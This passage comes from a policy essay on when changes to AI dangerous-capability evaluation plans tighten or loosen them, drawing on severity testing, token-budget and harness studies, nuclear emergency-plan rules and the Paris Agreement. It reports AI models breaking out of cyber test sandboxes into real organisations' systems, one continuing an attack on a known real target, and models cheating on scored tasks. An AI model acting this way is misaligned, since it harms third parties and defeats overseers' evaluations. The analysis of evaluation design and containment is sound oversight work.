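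The parties would also need to say whose version of severity they mean. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, contrasts Mayo's version with that of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by the probability of the evidence given background knowledge alone. If the hypothesis has even prior odds, a pass scores 0.90/0.55, or 1.64, under plan A and 0.40/0.25, or 1.60, under plan B. Plan A is therefore slightly more severe by Popper's measure, but plan B is more severe by Mayo's.

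Mayo's severity also depends on the actual result and on the exact claim. Consider a model that solves 9 of the 50 tasks and so just passes the example plan. If its true success rate were 20%, it would have scored higher than 9 about 56% of the time, so the pass is weak evidence that its rate is below 20%. Under the same plan, a model that solves only 3 tasks passes with much higher severity, because a model with a true rate of 20% would have scored higher than 3 over 99% of the time.

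#### Changes made after seeing results

Severity also depends on how the developer arrived at the final version of a test. Mayo disagrees on this point with followers of the likelihood principle, who hold that the evidence in a set of data doesn't depend on when the experimenter planned to stop collecting it. Mayo objects that an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the result looks right is more likely to reach a false conclusion, even if the final data look the same.

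A change that tightens a plan before testing can loosen it if made after the results are in. Suppose the current tasks have an 80% chance of raising an alarm about a dangerous model, and a fresh set has an 85% chance. Switching to the fresh set before testing is a tightening. But if the developer switches only after the current tasks raise an alarm, the model is flagged only if both sets raise one. If the results are independent, the chance of that is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, which is lower than the 80% chance without the switch.

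Comparing alarm probabilities is therefore enough only before testing, so later changes need the stricter rule described earlier, that an unreviewed change may only add alarms. Replacing the old set of tasks would break that rule.

Mayo thinks some choices made after seeing data are legitimate. In her example, investigators find a suspect by searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal's DNA. Although the suspect was found by using the data, the match is strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. Similarly, AI testers might find that a model's answer copied, word for word, a long solution in its training data. They would have found the problem only after seeing the answer, but coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. A vague feeling that the task was too easy would be much weaker grounds for removing it.

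The psychologist Daniël Lakens applies Mayo's approach to research plans in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*. He considers five situations in which researchers may need to depart from a plan:

- something unforeseen happens
- the plan contains an error
- the plan leaves out information
- an untested assumption turns out to be wrong
- a supporting hypothesis turns out to be false

Lakens asks researchers to assess how a departure from the plan affects both the validity of their conclusion and the test's severity. The two can conflict. If a scoring program has been counting some failed hacking attempts as successes, repairing it makes the score more accurate but an alarm less likely. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that following a registered plan too strictly can keep researchers using a faulty procedure. Under a one-way rule, the developer could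 still repair the program but would need the reviewer's approval before relying on the lower score.

Rubin objects that allowing such departures undermines the calculation of severity. A researcher who would use a different analysis whenever the data seemed to require it is following a procedure with many possible branches. Nobody knows how many, so nobody can calculate the procedure's error rate. He quotes Mayo's remark that severity in such a case is "low because we don't have a clue how to compute it". The problem would affect much of science, since on average across the five fields Rubin surveys, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans.

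A one-way rule avoids part of this problem. If unreviewed changes must preserve every alarm that the approved plan would have raised, they can't increase the chance that a dangerous model passes, however many changes the developer makes. They can increase the chance of a false alarm by an unknown amount, but the developer chose to make the changes and bears most of the consequences. Rubin's objection is still serious for late changes that the reviewer approves, since those can remove alarms.

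### What a reviewer can check before a model exists

The next table shows how each standard would treat some changes made before testing. "Severity" means the severity of a pass. For the shorter test, this assumes that a 30% success rate is dangerous.

| Change | Stringency | Informativeness | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold from 20% to 15%, publishing the score | Free | Free | Free |
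| Raise the threshold from 20% to 30%, publishing the score | Review | Free | Review |
| Use 25 tasks instead of 50, keeping the 20% threshold | Review | Review | Review |
| Replace plan A with plan B | Free | Review | Free |
| Replace plan B with plan A | Review | Free | Review |

Stringency and severity agree here because a pass is severe when dangerous models rarely pass, but a reviewer needs different evidence to assess each. To assess stringency, the reviewer needs the probability of an alarm at each level of danger. To assess severity, the reviewer needs that probability for dangerous models, the actual result, and a record of any changes made along the way. A full assessment of severity therefore has to wait until testing is over. Informativeness requires the most data, because the reviewer needs the probability of every possible result at every level of danger.

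Any of these probabilities is very hard to measure against real danger because benchmarks, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, are only proxies for real-world performance. A reviewer can calculate how often a model that solves 30% of hacking tasks would raise an alarm, as in the earlier table, but not how often a model that could help bring down a power grid would. Measuring that directly would require many models already known to be dangerous. By a standard sample-size calculation, each plan would need about 200 of them to reliably distinguish an 80% alarm rate from a 90% one.

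A reviewer can establish some tightenings on paper by checking whether any possible set of results would raise an alarm under the old plan but not under the new one. If none would, the new plan is at least as stringent, whatever the true alarm rates are. The lower threshold and the second attempt from the previous section both pass this check. Because the check requires no model and no estimate of danger, it is the best test for which changes a developer may make freely.

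Informativeness is more useful once a change has gone to review. Replacing plan B with plan A would loosen a developer's plan, but the developer can make a good argument that the new results would better show which models are dangerous. The reviewer can weigh that benefit against the extra dangerous models that would pass.

When the paper check is inconclusive, the developer can run both plans on its older models. If the new plan repeatedly fails to flag a model that the old plan flags, the change isn't a tightening. If the plans agree on every older model, that is much weaker evidence that the change is a tightening, because the next model may have abilities that the older ones lacked.

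## Stronger elicitation, harder tests and new hazards: do they always tighten a plan?

Developers will mostly use the free path to test more, by drawing out more of a model's ability, setting it harder tasks or covering more dangers. Depending on what else in the plan stays the same, each of these changes can let through a model that the baseline plan would have caught, even though they all sound like tightenings.

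### More attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any task in the example plan on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve two or three of the 50 and pass easily. If attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once rises to 40% with ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% with fifty (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The same model would then solve about 20 tasks with ten attempts each or about 46 with fifty, well over the threshold of 10.

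The extra attempts tighten the plan if the threshold stays at 20%. Raising the threshold in proportion to the number of attempts can loosen it, as in the earlier package of two attempts and a 40% threshold.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks suit a model and others are beyond it. The 5% average could come from a model with a 50% chance of solving each of 5 tasks and no chance on the other 45. Ten attempts would raise its score to only 10%, and fifty would add almost nothing. A developer therefore can't tell from a one-attempt score how much ten attempts would raise it.

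A developer might also switch from one attempt to ten but make each a tenth as long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the UK's AISI, compared one long attempt with ten short ones under the same total budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At the full budget, the short attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 28 percentage points. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, however, they did better only when the total budget was large. Three of the newest models still did worse with ten attempts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the study used only twelve of its problems. Switching to ten attempts is therefore sure to tighten a plan only if each attempt gets at least as large a budget as the single attempt had.

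Testing with repeated attempts can also exaggerate a danger. One success in fifty attempts helps someone only if they can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually can, because the working attempt gets them into the system. An amateur with fifty protocols for making a pathogen would struggle to pick out the correct one. Adding attempts tightens the plan in both cases, but more of the added alarms in biology would probably be false.

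For cyberattacks, cost gives some idea of how many attempts are realistic. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the evaluation company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt would pay about $200 per success, which would deter few people. A plan could use such estimates to justify its number of attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gave one framework 75% for linking elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. It called for the framework to state its assumptions about those resources.

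### A larger computing budget

Testers can also let each attempt run longer. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling added the same amount, this model would reach the example plan's 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens, so it would score below the threshold in a test that stopped at 10 million.

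AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased this estimate greatly, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Larger budgets produce much smaller gains on other tests. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models.

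| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

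The gains on the software tests are small partly because typical budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely moved even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. A developer could announce a similar increase for a dangerous-capability test and trigger almost no additional alarms. The change would still be free under a one-way rule, but the reviewer shouldn't give the developer much credit for it.

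A larger budget can lower a score if the plan counts only a model's final answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was correct. When they instead counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. To make sure a larger budget tightens the plan, the developer should count a correct answer whenever the model gives it.

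Keeping a small token budget can be legitimate. AISI caps the tests behind its published time horizons at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap also makes models easier to compare. A developer can run the capped test to get comparable scores and use a longer test to raise alarms.

Human effort matters as well as computing power. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) tested how well models could speed up low-level programs that run on AI chips. In the benchmark's original results, the best solutions from several models ran 1.05 times as fast as the starting code. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the project, including building a better agent and improving the prompts. The same models then reached 1.81 times. METR also removed or repaired some poor tasks, but it attributes the gain mainly to elicitation.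 A gain that large could easily take a model past a threshold.

### A different harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls which tools the model can use and what it can remember between steps. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Those two scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, but with both at the maximum, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

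The puzzles don't test for danger, but on a hacking test with a threshold of 80%, a model could likewise trigger an alarm with one harness and pass with the other. A developer could have a sensible reason for proposing the weaker harness, such as comparing different companies' models on equal terms, which is why ARC Prize uses its standard harness. In an evaluation plan, the change would still be a loosening.

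It is often hard to tell in advance which harness or setting is stronger. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and only 17.5% with it set to "low". METR (2026) replaced its simple general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, and found no significant improvement for either model it tested. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of METR's statistical resamples, nearly a tie, and Codex in only 14.5%.

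A routine change of software can lower scores. When METR (2026) moved its tests from its own infrastructure to AISI's widely used Inspect framework, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse on the same tasks. The difference almost disappeared on METR's newer set of tasks, so it may not matter much in practice. But nobody could have told from a description of the move whether it would tighten or loosen the plan. The developer should therefore run the tests on both the old and new software and act on an alarm from either.

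The plan also needs a rule for scoring cheating, since more attempts and better tools give a model more chances to cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that METR estimated the length of task the model could complete at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at over 270 hours, beyond the range METR considers reliable, if it counted as success. A developer that increased the number of attempts but also began to count cheating as failure could therefore get a lower score than before. The scoring change needs review because it can only remove alarms.

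### Harder tasks

Adding difficult tasks can loosen a plan by lowering the model's score. Suppose a model solves 15 of the example plan's 50 tasks. Its score of 30% raises an alarm. The developer then adds 50 harder tasks, and the model solves 4 of them. It now passes with 19 of 100, or 19%, even though it has shown more ability than before.

The same thing happens to any model that does moderately well on the old tasks and badly on the new ones. With two equal sets, a model reaches a combined threshold of 20% only if its scores on the two sets add up to at least 40%.

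Separate thresholds solve the problem. The original 50 tasks keep their threshold of 10, the new tasks get their own, and reaching either threshold raises an alarm. The model in the example would still raise an alarm by solving 15 of the original tasks, however it did on the new ones. This arrangement is a tightening even if the developer picks a poor threshold for the new tasks, because at worst the new tasks never raise an alarm and the plan is as stringent as it was.

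METR's own tests show how changing the mix of tasks can affect models differently. METR uses its main set of tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, here the length of task that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53.

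| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The new tasks would have tightened a plan that raised an alarm at a horizon of three hours, because GPT-5 would have passed on the old tasks but triggered the alarm on the new ones. They would have loosened a plan with its alarm at five minutes, because both versions of GPT-4 would have stopped triggering it. Some of these differences are due to chance, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. METR also had good reasons for the update, which lowered the upper end of its margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a developer with equally good reasons could loosen its plan by accident.

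Harder tasks also need larger token budgets. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an AI agent thousands of tokens, while an hour-long task takes millions. One of its simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. If a developer added tasks like that but kept a 2.5-million-token limit, every model would fail them. With separate thresholds this would do no direct harm, but the developer could cite the failures as evidence that its model was safe.

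### Harder attacks

Harder tasks in a capability test make a model look less capable, which reduces alarms, but harder attacks in a safeguard test increase alarms because they make the model's protections look weaker.

Suppose a plan raises an alarm if more than 5% of attacks get past the safeguards, and 8 out of 100 do. If the developer adds 100 stronger attacks and 30 of them succeed, the combined rate rises from 8% to 19%. If it adds 100 crude attacks and none succeeds, the rate falls to 4%, which is too low to raise the alarm. Adding weak attacks therefore lowers the rate in a safeguard test, just as adding hard tasks lowers the score in a capability test.

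A "stronger" attack may not succeed more often, because developers may have trained their safeguards on well-known sophisticated attacks and overlooked a simple request in an uncommon language. It is safer to keep the old attacks and give each group its own limit. Dilution isn't a problem when a single success is enough to raise an alarm, as with a rule that testers must find no universal jailbreak, so in that case extra attacks of any kind can only tighten the plan.

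### New hazards

Adding a test for a new hazard, with its own alarm, tightens the plan because it can't remove an alarm from any existing test. Such additions are often valuable. Their main drawback is that false alarms accumulate as tests are added.

Suppose a plan covers ten hazards with one test each, and each test has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm on a safe model. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty tests it is about 64%. Tests that share a harness or a scoring program are likely to give false alarms together, which would reduce these figures. If all ten always gave false alarms on the same models, the chance would stay at 5%.

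The extra false alarms make each alarm less convincing. Suppose each test also catches 80% of models that are dangerous in its own field, and that half of the models tested are safe and half are dangerous at hacking only. With the hacking test alone, 94% of the models flagged would be dangerous, compared with 69% with all ten tests. The ten-test plan would flag 87% of the dangerous models instead of 80%, but only because the other nine tests would raise false alarms on some models that happen to be dangerous at hacking.

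Adding tests raises the chance of at least one alarm, and the usual statistical remedy is to make each test harder to trigger. In the example plan, a model that solves 10% of tasks has about a 2.5% chance of reaching the threshold of 10. With ten similar tests, it would have a 22% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Raising every threshold to 12 tasks would cut that to about 3%, but the chance that a single test catches a model that solves 20% of tasks would fall from 56% to 29%. Raising the thresholds loosens the plan, so a developer that expects to need this remedy should ask the reviewer to approve the new tests and higher thresholds together before adding the tests.

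Adding hazards can also make a plan much worse at testing for the original ones, by taking resources from those tests. Suppose the reviewer has approved a baseline of ten attempts at each of the 50 hacking tasks, or 500 in all. The developer adds nine more hazards with 50 tasks each but keeps the total at 500 attempts, so each task now gets one. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have solved about 20 of the hacking tasks under the baseline, enough to raise an alarm. Under the revised plan, it would solve two or three and pass.

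The paper check will catch this if the plan states the number of attempts and the token budget for each test. The plan should also state how much specialist time each test needs, because computing may not be the main constraint. At AISI's average of $10 per run, 500 attempts would cost only about $5,000, but experts and secure test environments are harder to get at short notice.

Developers can save some resources without weakening the plan. In the example plan, testers could stop once a model has solved 10 tasks, which guarantees an alarm, or failed 41, which rules one out. The result would be the same as if they had run every task, although they would lose the exact score. AISI has released a more flexible tool, optstop, which continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Stopping on an estimate can change which models raise an alarm,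 so a developer that adopts such a tool should send the change to review.

### When testing does harm

The case for letting developers tighten plans freely depends on the assumption that too much testing mostly burdens the developers themselves. In 2026, several cyber evaluations harmed or endangered other people. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows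 of real data.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products, so that testers could measure their underlying ability. The models' own judgement wasn't reliable protection, since one continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, although a newer one stopped.

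Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review and found the first suspicious records. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a temporary halt to external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and a brief pause in internal ones. Both had resumed under stricter conditions by the time it was published. The post also mentions a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

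Several ways of tightening a plan increase this kind of risk. One is to run more attempts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, the example plan's 50 runs would have a 0.2% chance of causing an incident, while fifty attempts at each task would mean 2,500 runs and a chance of about 10%. These estimates are rough, because four of the six runs involved the same scenario and organisation, and Anthropic has since improved its controls. Harder tasks can also add to the risk. Anthropic warns that when a model can't complete a task, or its target is offline, it will often look for other routes, which may lead outside the exercise.

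A one-way rule therefore needs a limit on free tightening. The plan should set requirements for containment (the measures that keep a model inside the test), and any addition should meet them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a sealed environment with no internet access by default and to check it before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it as it works. If a developer wants to give a model internet access, remove safeguards or run it for longer without supervision, a reviewer should approve the containment first, even if the change would produce more alarms.

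Better containment can loosen a test. Anthropic's new monitoring system ends a task when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Suppose a model would have solved 11 tasks in the example plan, but the monitor ends two of them early. If those count as failures, the model scores 9 and passes, partly because it behaved dangerously. The developer could rerun the interrupted tasks, or count them as solved if they would change the result. An attempted escape could also trigger a separate alarm.

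That would make escape a new hazard in the plan, and developers have begun to test for it. Anthropic has added evaluations for the behaviour behind the incidents, including a deliberately misconfigured challenge that the model can't solve within the rules. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI ran that test in simulation, so no outside organisation was at risk.

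While a halt like Anthropic's lasts, the developer also gets no warnings from the halted tests. This needn't lead to the release of a dangerous model, provided the developer postpones the release of any model still waiting for those tests. On that condition, the plan could let the developer stop a harmful test immediately, and set separate rules for longer suspensions.

The table lists the direction of each change before testing begins, assuming the rest of the plan stays the same. Any addition that makes a test riskier to run must also meet the containment requirements.

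| Change | Direction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts per task | Tightening | The threshold stays the same, each attempt keeps its full budget and any success counts |
| Larger computing budget | Tightening | The threshold stays the same and a correct answer counts whenever the model gives it |
| New harness | Unclear | A tightening if the old harness stays in use and either can raise an alarm |
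| Cheating counted as failure instead of success | Loosening | None; it can only lower the score |
| Harder tasks, combined percentage score | Unclear | Can remove alarms about models that do poorly on the new tasks |
| Harder tasks, separate threshold | Tightening | The original tasks keep their own threshold and budget |
| More attacks in a safeguard test | Tightening | Each group has its own limit, or one success raises an alarm |
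| New hazard | Tightening | Existing tests keep their tasks, attempts, budgets and thresholds |
| Higher capability thresholds to offset false alarms | Loosening | None; it needs review even alongside new tests |
| Stricter containment | Unclear | Not a loosening if interrupted runs can't hide an alarm |

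## Two one-way rules already in use: nuclear emergency plans and climate pledges

American nuclear operators have worked under a one-way rule for their emergency plans since 1980, and a regulator enforces it. The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, has a weaker version. Each country is expected to make every new pledge stronger than the last, but the agreement gives nobody the power to reject a pledge that isn't.

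### The two tests for nuclear emergency plans

A nuclear power station's emergency plan sets out how staff will recognise an accident, warn the authorities and recommend measures such as evacuation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find these preparations adequate before it licenses a reactor. After that, a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.54(q) governs changes to the plan. The operator may make a change on its own only if it carries out and keeps an analysis showing that the change passes two tests:

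- the plan still meets the NRC's regulations, including 16 broad planning standards
- the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness

These tests have three possible outcomes. The examples come from the NRC's 2015 draft of *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors*, which the agency issued in final form in July 2016.

| Result of the analysis | What the operator must do | The NRC's example |
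|---|---|---|
| The plan would break a regulation | Request an exemption | Stop updating estimates of how long an evacuation would take |
| The plan complies but is less effective | Apply to amend its licence | Replace a full-time fire department on site with shift workers who have other duties, backed by a fire department further away |
| The plan complies and is as effective as before | Make the change and report it | Remove two shift positions that support the fire brigade |

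Both fire-brigade changes leave fewer people ready to fight a fire. The first needs approval because the operator's analysis found that firefighting would be slower. In the second, the operator re-examined the work of each shift and found that the remaining staff could still perform every emergency function in the plan. A separate fire-protection regulation had already allowed a smaller brigade, but the NRC stresses that the operator still had to show that the emergency plan would work as well as before.

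An operator that changes its plan without prior NRC approval must send the NRC a report, with a summary of its analysis, within 30 days of the change taking effect. NRC staff screen these changes and review a sample. Their review doesn't count as approval, so inspectors can still challenge a change later.

The NRC can approve a reduction. When an operator applies for one, the agency asks whether it still has "reasonable assurance" that the operator could protect the public in an emergency. It may decide that the change reduces nothing, that the plan is weaker but still adequate, or that the loss is unacceptable. The operator's own analysis determines only whether the NRC makes that judgement before the change is made.

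### What counts as a reduction

The rule's older wording required approval for changes that "decrease the effectiveness" of a plan, and industry feedback persuaded the NRC that the phrase needed explaining. The NRC (2009) proposed defining such a change as one that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function in a radiological emergency. In one of its examples, the closure of a major river bridge that outside help relied on would be a reduction if the next crossing added substantially to the response time and the operator had made no workable alternative arrangements.

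The 2009 text let operators offset a loss. Weakening a function didn't count as a reduction if the operator took measures to limit the impact, or if the reason for having the function had changed to match. The operator was to judge the overall effect on the plan. A second bridge can make up for the loss of the first because fire engines can use it to reach the same fire. AI evaluation plans need a stricter approach to offsetting, because an extra biology test does little to catch a model that is dangerous only at hacking.

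The NRC published its clarification in April 2011 and amended the rule itself later that year. The amended rule (Federal Register, 2011) took effect on 23 December. It adopted the 2009 definition and required the operator to write an analysis before acting alone. The NRC also issued the first edition of its guide (2011). Anderson (2012), an NRC branch chief, explained in an email to someone in the industry (*QUERY*) that the guide prevails where it conflicts with the clarification.

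The 2009 clarification also covers emergency action levels, the set readings and events that nuclear plants use to sort emergencies into four classes. Changing one of these levels reduces the emergency plan's effectiveness if it could place an accident in too low or too high a class. Too high a class is a problem because the response can harm the public. Declaring a general emergency, the highest class, leads to prompt protective measures around the plant, and evacuations can injure people.

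An operator therefore can't make its alarms more sensitive whenever it likes. But under the definition of stringency for AI plans, lowering a capability threshold always counts as tightening and needs no review. The AI definition is easier to apply, and it is reasonable as long as false alarms mainly waste the developer's time and money. If an alarm could hurt other people, for example by forcing the sudden withdrawal of a model that hospitals relied on, the nuclear approach would be better.

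Operators don't need approval to change the reading that triggers an alarm if it still represents the same danger. In one NRC example, an alarm goes off at the reading that corresponds to a radiation dose of 1 rem. A new monitor that works differently may give a different reading for the same dose, so the operator can update the alarm setting to match.

AI developers will want to make the same argument when they switch to harder tasks or a new harness, but they have no physical law connecting a score to a level of danger. To find the score on the new tasks that corresponds to 20% on the old ones, they would have to run several models on both sets, and the answer could differ between models.

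### How operators must compare the old and new plans

The NRC treats the effectiveness test as a yes-or-no question. There is no category for a "minor" reduction, so operators can't weaken a plan through a series of changes that each seem too small to matter. They can still make trivial edits, such as updating a telephone number, because these don't reduce the plan's effectiveness.

Operators must compare the changed plan with the plan the NRC approved, even if they believe they no longer need everything in it. The agency revised its guide partly because some operators hadn't done this. After four reactors closed permanently in 2013, operators at three sites improperly changed their emergency plans, assuming that closure had altered what the plans had to cover. A closed reactor can't have some of the accidents that a running one can, but its spent fuel pool can still catch fire. Closure may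 be a good reason for the NRC to approve a smaller plan, but the operator has to ask first. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping its biology test after training its model to refuse questions about biology.

It is less clear whether an operator can freely undo a voluntary improvement. The NRC's 2009 definition of an emergency plan includes changes made without the agency's approval, which suggests that the improvement becomes part of the baseline. But under the 2015 guidance, operators should compare changes with the "NRC-approved" plan. They should also consider the basis for earlier changes, whether or not the agency approved them, so an operator would at least have to look at why it made the improvement. An AI plan can avoid this uncertainty by stating how long a voluntary tightening must last.

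An operator can also loosen a deadline without changing the number of minutes. Suppose a plan gives emergency staff 60 minutes to relieve the control room. If the clock stops when they reach the building instead of when they are ready to work, the deadline is still 60 minutes, but they could take over much later. The NRC therefore treats a change in when a clock starts or stops as a potential reduction.

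AI evaluation plans also set time limits. A plan that requires tests every six months could count from the start of the last round or from the publication of its results. If the results are published two months after the round starts, counting from publication lengthens the interval between rounds to eight months.

Operators can't justify a change by arguing that an accident is unlikely. The NRC regards emergency planning as an extra layer of defence worth having whatever the odds of any particular accident, and it tells operators to leave those odds out of the analysis. A similar rule in an AI plan would stop a developer from dropping a test without review because it thought an attack improbable, though the developer could still make that argument to the reviewer.

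For some of the hardest changes, such as a new way of measuring response times, the NRC encourages operators to arrange a call with its staff first. The staff will discuss technical issues and explain the rule, but they can't comment on whether the change is a reduction, so the operator remains responsible for that conclusion.

The NRC also warns operators that "more" is not always "better". If a plan called for evacuating everyone within five miles of the plant, whatever the wind direction, people upwind would face the risks of evacuation without the benefit of avoiding radiation. The closest parallel in AI testing is a more demanding cyber evaluation that spills over into real networks. This is why additions to a plan also have to meet containment requirements.

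### Why promises above the legal minimum also count

Some operators promise more in their licence applications than the regulations explicitly require. An operator that later wants to drop the extra commitments may argue that it would still comply without them. The NRC rejects this argument because it addresses only the first test. The operator must also show that the plan would be as effective without the extra commitments.

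The second test matters because the planning standards are deliberately broad, while each plant has its own weaknesses. Suppose the general guidance calls for ten emergency workers on each shift and an operator promises fourteen. The plan may have needed the four extra workers to be adequate if the plant is so remote that reinforcements take two hours to arrive, but removing them might do no harm if the operator added them only out of caution. The operator can't tell which is true from the number alone, so it has to find out why it made the commitment.

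A promise made only as a precaution can later become necessary. If the main road to the plant closed, for example, the four extra workers might have to manage alone for longer. The operator therefore needs to consider current conditions as well as its original reasons for the promise.

The NRC also had a legal argument for holding operators to the surplus. An operator that made its emergency plan less effective would be running the plant with a plan at a level of effectiveness the NRC had never authorised. The NRC reasoned that this would expand the operator's authority under its licence, and that American court decisions require a licence amendment for such an expansion.

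AI plans should record the reason for each commitment beside it. Suppose a developer agrees to ten attempts per task because its test has only 50 tasks and a single attempt at each would give an unreliable result. Three years later, a reviewer who sees only "ten attempts" can't tell whether five would be enough. Written reasons would also help the developer show that an old precaution no longer serves any purpose.

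The drawback is that an operator that must keep every promise has less reason to make generous ones. A later section examines this problem for AI developers.

### Proposals to relax the nuclear rule

*Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, an unsigned and undated document in the NRC's files, proposes deleting the effectiveness test. Operators would own and manage "the margin" above compliance, and could make any change as long as the plan still met the regulations. They would still report each change within 30 days. A change would count as accepted if the NRC did not object within 180 days of receiving it.

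This would save operators from applying for licence amendments, and the NRC would keep some oversight. But a plant could operate under a weaker plan while the NRC was deciding whether to object. The remote plant in the earlier example could cut its shifts from fourteen emergency workers to ten immediately.

The NRC itself proposed a milder change in July 2026 (NRC, 2026). *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would apply the effectiveness test only to "risk-significant" planning standards, which cover emergency classification, notification, accident assessment, protective actions, and adequate staffing and facilities. For the rest of the plan, operators would only have to show that they still complied with the regulations. Training and drills appear to fall into this second group. If so, an operator that had promised more drills than the regulations require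 could cut back to the minimum without asking the NRC first.

There is a reasonable case for concentrating review on the functions that matter most in an accident. Reviewers' time is limited, and the NRC has been losing experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. But the same package would also stop requiring operators to have people with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme review all of it. The NRC considers that requirement redundant given its own oversight programme.

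The proposal would also end the requirement to update evacuation estimates between the national censuses held every ten years, so operators could stop those updates without an exemption. The one-way rule restricts operators but not the regulator, which can lower the legal minimum for everyone.

The July document is only a proposal, and the NRC opened it to public comment for 45 days. It responds to President Trump's May 2025 order, which gave the agency 18 months to complete its new rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The deadline is therefore in November 2026. The full effectiveness test still applies until a final rule takes effect.

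### Can a country lower its climate pledge?

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Article 4.3 states that each successive pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Article 4.11 lets a country adjust an existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

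Neither article expressly forbids a country to lower its pledge. Whether a country may do so became an urgent question in 2017, when the Trump administration was considering whether to stay in the agreement with a weaker pledge. Some lawyers thought that a treaty permitting upward adjustments implicitly ruled out downward ones.

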